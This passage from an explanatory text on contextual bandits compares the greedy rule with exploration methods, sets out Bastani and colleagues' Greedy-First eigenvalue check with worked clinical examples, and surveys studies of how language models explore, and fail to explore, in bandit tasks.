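| Epsilon-greedy | 58 | 6 | 66 | 19 |
| Cover | 153 | 10 | 144 | 29 |

With costs of −1 and 0, the greedy rule was a close second to RegCB, and the two did not differ significantly on 295 of the 516 datasets. This is partly because 362 of the datasets have at most 1,000 cases, and with so few cases only fairly large differences are significant.

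Bastani and colleagues cite an early version of this study as showing that the greedy rule beat a wide range of methods on more than 400 datasets. The published counts don't support this. Even against Cover, the weakest of the other methods in the table, the greedy rule was significantly better on only 153 of 317 datasets.

The coding matters because every estimate starts at zero. An untried action looks as if it were always wrong if a right answer costs −1 and a wrong one 0 (a pessimistic start), and always right if the costs are 0 and 1 (an optimistic start). The pessimistic coding gave significantly better results on 132 datasets and worse results on 42, although an optimistic start might be expected to help a greedy learner. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because early answers are often wrong, so "wrong" is a good first guess. They also warn that a pessimistic start can hurt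 the greedy rule on some problems. Adding a baseline cost that all actions share, and that the learner adjusts quickly, can help.

### What these datasets favour

The greedy rule did worse than Cover-NU on small datasets and on difficult ones. With costs of −1 and 0, it had 13 more losses than wins on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, but 24 more wins than losses on the rest. It also had 13 more losses than wins on datasets where a learner that always saw the right answer still erred on more than 20 percent of cases.

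The greedy rule also did better against Cover-NU when there were only two actions. It had 15 more wins than losses on the 239 datasets with two labels, where each label is an action, but 4 more losses than wins on the 83 with three or more. This fits the theory of varied contexts, in which a third treatment can look second best for every patient, so the greedy rule stops choosing it.

Most datasets in the collection have only two labels, so a learner could infer from the feedback on one label whether the other was correct. The greedy learner in the comparison didn't do this and updated only its estimate for the label it chose. But every label in these datasets is correct for some cases, so the data rarely include an action that is worse for everybody, as a treatment can be.

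Bietti and colleagues also shuffled each dataset, so the relation between contexts and right answers didn't drift over time. They name this lack of drift as a key limitation of their study. When the relation does drift, a treatment can improve after the greedy doctor has stopped using it, and the doctor won't find out.

In the newer marketing simulation by Li and colleagues, the greedy method kept up with the others only when it used many facts about each customer.

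The greedy rule compares well partly because the algorithms it is tested against explore too much. Bietti and colleagues conclude that methods designed for the worst case often do this on ordinary data. In simulations with yes-or-no rewards, Bastani and colleagues found that the greedy rule had far lower regret than a version of UCB. They suspect this is because that version's allowance for uncertainty grows exponentially with the size of the contexts. A better-designed exploration algorithm might therefore reduce the greedy rule's advantage.

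Error counts also don't measure how useful the records are for answering later questions. To estimate how another policy would have done, analysts usually weight each result by the inverse of the probability with which the learner chose that action. A greedy learner gives every action except its current favorite a probability of zero, so its records can't support such an estimate. On datasets with at least 10,000 cases, records from epsilon-greedy gave accurate estimates for a policy that chooses at random, while records from the greedy rule, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor ones.

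### Greedy-First

Comparing predictions with outcomes can't expose a decoy. But the doctor also knows which patients got which treatment, and can look for kinds of patients who have rarely received one of the treatments.

Bastani and colleagues built such a check into an algorithm called Greedy-First. For each arm $i$, the learner adds up $XX^\top$ over all the contexts in which it chose that arm:

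$$\Sigma_i(t)=\sum_{s\le t,\ a_s=i}X_sX_s^\top .$$

The proof for two treatments used the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix to measure what the learner knows about an arm, and Greedy-First monitors the same number. The learner acts greedily for $t_0$ rounds without checking. From then on, it stays greedy unless

$$\min_i\ \lambda_{\min}\bigl(\Sigma_i(t)\bigr)<\frac{\lambda_0\,t}{4},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the diversity constant that the designer expects. If this happens, the learner switches permanently to a method called OLS Bandit, which gives each arm some trials on a fixed schedule whatever the estimates are.

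Greedy-First has regret of order $\log T$ for any number of arms, even without covariate diversity. The proof for the greedy rule used covariate diversity only to show that every arm's smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0t/4$, which Greedy-First checks directly. That proof applies as long as the condition holds, and the OLS Bandit guarantee applies after a switch. The OLS Bandit guarantee requires the margin condition, and each arm must either be clearly best for a varied group of patients or fall clearly short of the best arm for every patient.

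With two arms and true covariate diversity, Greedy-First never switches with probability at least

$$1-\frac{2d}{C_1}\,e^{-C_1t_0},\qquad C_1=\frac{\lambda_0}{40\,x_{\max}^2}.$$

In the clinic where the doctor knew that both treatments cure half of all patients, $C_1$ is 1/80. The formula then guarantees a 95 percent chance of no false alarm only if $t_0$ is at least about 650. The true risk of a false alarm is much smaller, because each treatment goes to about half the patients and the alarm goes off only if one treatment's share falls below an eighth.

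### The check on a small data set

Now suppose the doctor also has to learn each treatment's average cure rate, so the context is $(1, 1)$ for a young patient and $(1,-1)$ for an old one. A cures 70 percent of the young and B cures 50 percent, but A failed on its only young patient. After 200 patients, half of them young, A has gone to 1 young patient and 11 old ones. Its matrix is

$$\Sigma_A=1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+11\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}12&-10\\-10&12\end{pmatrix},$$

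with eigenvalues of 22 and 2, each twice the number of patients in one age group. If the doctor set $\lambda_0$ to 0.1, the threshold is $0.1\times200/4=5$. The smaller eigenvalue is below it, so the alarm sounds. B has gone to 99 young patients and 89 old ones, and its smallest eigenvalue is 178. Counting A's patients wouldn't have revealed that almost none were young.

The alarm can also sound when the doctor is right. Suppose another doctor gives A to 95 young patients and 5 old ones, and learns correctly that A is better for the young and worse for the old. A's smallest eigenvalue is 10. From then on only young patients get A, and they all have the same context, so the eigenvalue stays at 10 while the threshold keeps rising. The alarm sounds just after patient 400. If A's patients had test results of 0.5 and 1 in equal numbers instead, its smallest eigenvalue would grow by about 4 for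 every 100 of them, and a low enough $\lambda_0$ would avoid the alarm.

### False alarms and late alarms

Greedy-First always switches to exploration if one arm is worse than another for everybody. Any rule with logarithmic regret must use such an arm less and less often, so the arm's smallest eigenvalue eventually falls below a threshold that rises in proportion to time. A doctor who rightly gives up a treatment that cures 30 percent of patients for one that cures 50 percent will therefore trigger the switch. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker could then either test the neglected arm or drop it and stay greedy. The check is no help in making that choice, because it detects a lack of data on the arm without measuring how good the arm is.

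Greedy-First can also switch because of a gap in the data that doesn't affect predictions. For the patient record that lists two blood pressures and the difference between them, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero, so Greedy-First would switch at the first check even though the doctor's predictions are no worse.

The designer often doesn't know $\lambda_0$. Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it by dividing the smallest eigenvalue for any arm after $t_0$ rounds by $2t_0$. Unless that eigenvalue is zero, no alarm can then sound before round $8t_0$, because the eigenvalues never fall and the threshold takes that long to reach the smallest one. If $t_0$ is 1,000, a doctor who abandoned a good treatment in the first few rounds could go without using it for 8,000 patients. A shorter $t_0$ allows an earlier alarm but makes the estimate less reliable.

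### How Greedy-First performed

Bastani and colleagues tested Greedy-First in simulations with and without an intercept. Without an intercept, it never switched to exploring and did as well as the greedy rule. With one, it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one set and 139 in another, and had lower average regret than both the greedy rule and the methods that always explored. So staying greedy was good enough in most runs, and a minority of failures probably caused most of the greedy rule's linear average regret.

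They also turned four health datasets into bandit problems, the same way as in the larger comparison, and averaged the results over 100 random orders of patients.

| Data | Features | Arms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 14 | 2 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Eye movements | 27 | 3 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 35 | 3 | Greedy got stuck; Greedy-First did best, just ahead of OLS Bandit |
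| Warfarin doses | 93 | 3 | Greedy did best, followed by Greedy-First |

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the arms are low, medium and high doses. Very few patients need the high dose, and the greedy rule never gave it. Greedy-First detected that this arm had too little data and started to explore, but learning who needed the high dose took more patients than the dataset contained. The greedy rule therefore made fewer mistakes overall, even though it gave the wrong dose to every patient who needed a high one. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy rule would perform poorly if mistakes on those patients counted for more. They also expect the other methods to overtake it with enough patients.

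### Language models as players

Researchers have also tested whether large language models explore without being programmed with a bandit rule. The model reads a description of the arms and the results so far, then picks the next arm, without any further training. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) was an early study that tested 32 prompt designs. Only one led to reliable exploration, according to Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) in *DORA Explorer*. In that design, GPT-4 reasoned step by step from a summary of past results that a separate program had prepared.

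*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined three reasons language models make poor choices: greediness, *frequency bias* (a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history), and a *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has. Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed this gap.

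Gurjar and colleagues measured how often a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, stopped choosing the best arm. They ran it 20 times for 500 rounds at several *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The table compares it with standard algorithms, which they ran 1,000 times.

| Player | Runs in which it never chose the best arm in the second half | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
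| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy rule | 46.5% | 48.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 23% | 45.0 |
| UCB | 1.1% | 17.6 |

At temperature 0, the model chose the best arm in only 10 percent of all rounds, as would be expected if it picked an arm at the start and kept it. It therefore did worse than the greedy rule, which abandons an arm when its average falls far enough. A temperature of 1.5 prevented this failure but produced more invalid answers and less consistent use of the best arm. DORA asks the model for several different actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to it, and picks among them at random. In the bandit test, a fixed schedule reduced the randomness over time, but in DORA's main version the model chooses at each step whether to explore and how much.

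Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two assistants with unknown success rates. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B often settled on one assistant early and used it for nearly all 50 rounds, whether or not it was better. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others.

When the assistants' success rates were 60 and 40 percent, Qwen ended up mostly using the worse one in 50 percent of runs. With the same rates, the greedy doctor in the two-arm trap gets stuck a little over a quarter of the time. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced Qwen's figure to 23.3 percent, and giving Qwen scores calculated by a separate program reduced the figure to zero. Qwen could therefore follow an exploration rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic for it.

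Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found a similar tendency to stick with one arm in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. When two arms each gave a reward 25 percent of the time, each model at temperature 0 chose one arm at least 80 percent of the time in 90 percent or more of the runs. This didn't lower their expected reward, because the arms were equally good. When one arm gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, the models chose the better one in 95 to 98 percent of rounds. But they almost always chose the first-named arm in the opening round, which happened to be the better one, so the test shows little about how well they would recover from a bad start. The models also had to answer with a single token and couldn't write out any reasoning first.

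The names of the arms can affect a language model's choices as much as the rewards it observes. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had regret of about 0.15, measured as a share of the largest possible loss. This matched UCB, although OLMo-3.1 32B did worse. When the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task, and Gemini's to between 0.17 and 0.27.

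A misleading name works like a bad prior, because the model never tries the arm that would correct it. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive ones. Austin and colleagues think this is because the models have a prior about the scale of rewards. If so, a negative reward makes the untried arms look better by comparison, as optimistic starting values do.

Models that write about exploring don't necessarily explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning. How strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or new the chosen option was, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground it covered.

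Exploration also varies greatly between models and with training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave models up to 100 steps to gather information in three simulated environments, with no other task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 90 percent of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 about half. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 percent, whereas Schmied and colleagues' training increased exploration. The effect of training probably depends on whether the training tasks reward finding things out. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, so the failure rates may not apply to them.
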